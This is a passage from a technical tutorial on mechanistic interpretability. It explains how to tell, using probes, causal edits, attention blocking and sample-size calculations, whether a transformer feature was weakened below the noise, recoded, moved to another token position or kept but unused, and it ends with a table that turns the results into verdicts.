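Flipping only axis 2 would also reverse every answer, but it is a worse edit by Canby and colleagues' measures. Both flips have a completeness of 1, because a validation probe that multiplies the two axes outputs −z after either one. Flipping axis 3 leaves a probe for s unaffected, so its selectivity with respect to s is also 1. Flipping axis 2 reverses s, so its selectivity with respect to s is 0. Neither edit is perfectly selective for every property, because reversing z must also reverse either s or s·z.

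In a real model, the researcher also has to choose how strong to make an edit. Canby and colleagues found that beyond a certain strength, selectivity fell and reliability stopped improving. It is therefore best to set the strength with validation probes before looking at the model's output, so that the desired result can't influence the choice.

A linear probe after the later MLP block reads z from axis 4 with nearly 100 percent accuracy. Replacing the attention outputs at this position with their averages doesn't change this, so the block recovered z from the state at this position. Replacing axis 3 with a random sign lowers the later probe's accuracy back to 54.0 percent, so the block recovered z from the product.

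We conclude that z is recoded. After the head, at this position and with a noise level of 0.1, a logistic probe can barely detect z, but the state still encodes it as a product that a later MLP block uses.

### When nothing reads the product

Suppose the stream is the same, but no later component multiplies axes 2 and 3. The nonlinear probe still recovers z almost every time. Flipping axis 3 now has no effect on the output, and linear probe accuracy stays at 54.0 percent through the remaining layers. We conclude that z is present but unused on the tested inputs.

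The final softmax counts as a later component. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* considers states in four clusters arranged like the values of axes 2 and 3. If four output words have weights pointing toward (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the most likely word identifies the cluster and therefore z. The paper also proves that, under a restriction on the probes, the output chosen by a linear classifier with only two options can't leak the feature this way. An experimenter who compares only the scores for "yes" and "no" could miss an effect on the choice among other words.

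Bracket-matching models show how easy it is to overstate this verdict. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets. Predicting a closing bracket requires the type of the most recent bracket still open. Linear probes could also read the depth, the number of brackets open at that point. On the harder versions of the task, the probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, yet removing the probe's directions from the stream did not reduce the model's accuracy.

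But when Sharma and colleagues edited the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, they found that the depth and distance directions help direct attention. (Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting.) The null result for the residual stream therefore applies only to the edit they made there and doesn't rule out other uses of depth in the model.

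A null result also needs a positive control. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a suitable one for a probe's direction, which tests Llama-2-7B on the birth years of named people. Earlier work had already found a linear direction that changes the model's answer, so if a new probe's direction doesn't change it, the problem is with the probe. The model is given a sentence to complete, such as "[name] was born in 19", and the possible next digits are averaged, weighted by their probabilities. This average can reveal a shift too small to change the model's top choice.

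Another way to test whether the model uses a direction is to compute how strongly the output responds to it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed the final state before the model's answer with a sparse autoencoder, which represents a state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It ranked the entries once by their alignment with a probe's weights and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", then intervened on the entries selected by each ranking and on random controls. The paper concludes that many of the entries a probe relies on do not drive the model's behaviour.

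In the original example, where a later block does read the product, the gradient with respect to axis 3 is positive about as often as it is negative because s is random. It averages to zero over many inputs, so the ranking should use its absolute value on each input.

### When there is no second copy

Now suppose that axes 2 and 3 hold only unrelated random signs, so all that remains of z is 0.01z on axis 1. The best possible rule is to guess z from the sign of axis 1, which is right 54.0 percent of the time at this noise level, so no probe can do better. If no other position holds z, we conclude that the head has weakened z below the noise.

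The verdict depends on the noise level. With a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the accuracy on axis 1 would be nearly 100 percent. Without noise, the shrinkage does not lower the accuracy a probe can reach. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows this for a filter that shrinks some directions without reducing any to zero. If an invertible matrix A shrinks the states around a fixed point, replacing a probe's weights w with (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and adjusting its constant restores its old scores. In the paper's tests on three models and seven features, newly trained probes had an average balanced accuracy of 0.893 both with and without the filter.

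The new weight on axis 1 is 100, but it amplifies the noise as much as the signal, so the accuracy is still 54.0 percent. The same limit applies to a later component that reads axis 1, provided the noise is interference within the model rather than something the experimenter added for the test.

### When another token position holds the bit

Finally, suppose the current position has no second copy of z, but an earlier position holds z at full size. Just after the head, every probe at the current position scores at most 54.0 percent. A later attention head then copies z from the earlier position, and a linear probe at the current position recovers z with nearly 100 percent accuracy.

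If the researcher blocks attention from the current position to the earlier one, the later probe's accuracy falls back to 54.0 percent. Blocking attention to an unrelated position changes nothing. So the earlier position holds z, and the model retrieves it from there. Probing that position before the cancellation shows whether it held z all along. In a decoder-only model it must have, because attention never carries information back to an earlier position.

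Sharma and colleagues found a case of such retrieval in their bracket models. The type of an open bracket is available at its own position, and the closing position needs it. Blocking the second layer's attention to the correct open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking its attention to a random position lowered accuracy by 0.014.

They also patched states from a clean run into a corrupted one at the closing position. Patching before the second layer's attention block restored essentially none of the correct predictions, while patching after it restored all of them. A probe at the closing position could therefore fail to detect the open bracket's type before that block, even though the model was about to use this information.

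### How many test examples "near chance" requires

A probe with a true accuracy of 54 percent can easily seem no better than chance on a small test set. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, a study of brain recordings, uses the binomial distribution to set the threshold for beating chance. With 200 test examples of a yes-or-no feature, accuracy must exceed 56 percent to be significant at the 0.05 level. This probe would exceed that threshold only about a quarter of the time.

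To exclude an accuracy of 54 percent, the upper confidence limit has to fall below it. Suppose the researcher uses a one-sided 95 percent limit and wants an 80 percent chance of success if the probe is really guessing. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, and the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result is about 0.5, so the test set needs

n ≈ [(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5 / 0.04]² ≈ 970

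independent examples. Excluding 51 percent takes 16 times as many, about 15,500, because the margin is a quarter as large. The 0.842 allows for the fact that a guessing probe will score above 50 percent on about half of all test sets.

### From results to verdicts

The table assumes that the blocking test has confirmed the cancellation and that probes could read the feature before it.

| Verdict | Probes just after the component | Edits and later layers | Further test |
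|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened below the noise | All fail at the stated noise level but succeed with less noise | The feature does not return, and no other position supplies it | Measure the smallest change along the feature's direction that affects the output |
| Recoded | A frozen probe fails, but a fresh linear or nonlinear probe succeeds | Flipping the new form changes the output | Erase the new form and check that later layers no longer recover the feature |
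| Moved to another position | All fail here, but a probe at another position succeeds | The feature returns here only if attention can reach that position | Block attention to that position, and to a random one for comparison |
| Present but unused | At least one succeeds | Flipping every known copy leaves the output unchanged, while a positive control changes it | Repeat the flips at other layers, on inputs that require the feature |
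| Undecided | All score near chance, but the test set is too small or the probes miss a planted code | The edit is incomplete, or control edits do as much damage | Enlarge the test set, retrain the probes on more data, or use a more selective edit |
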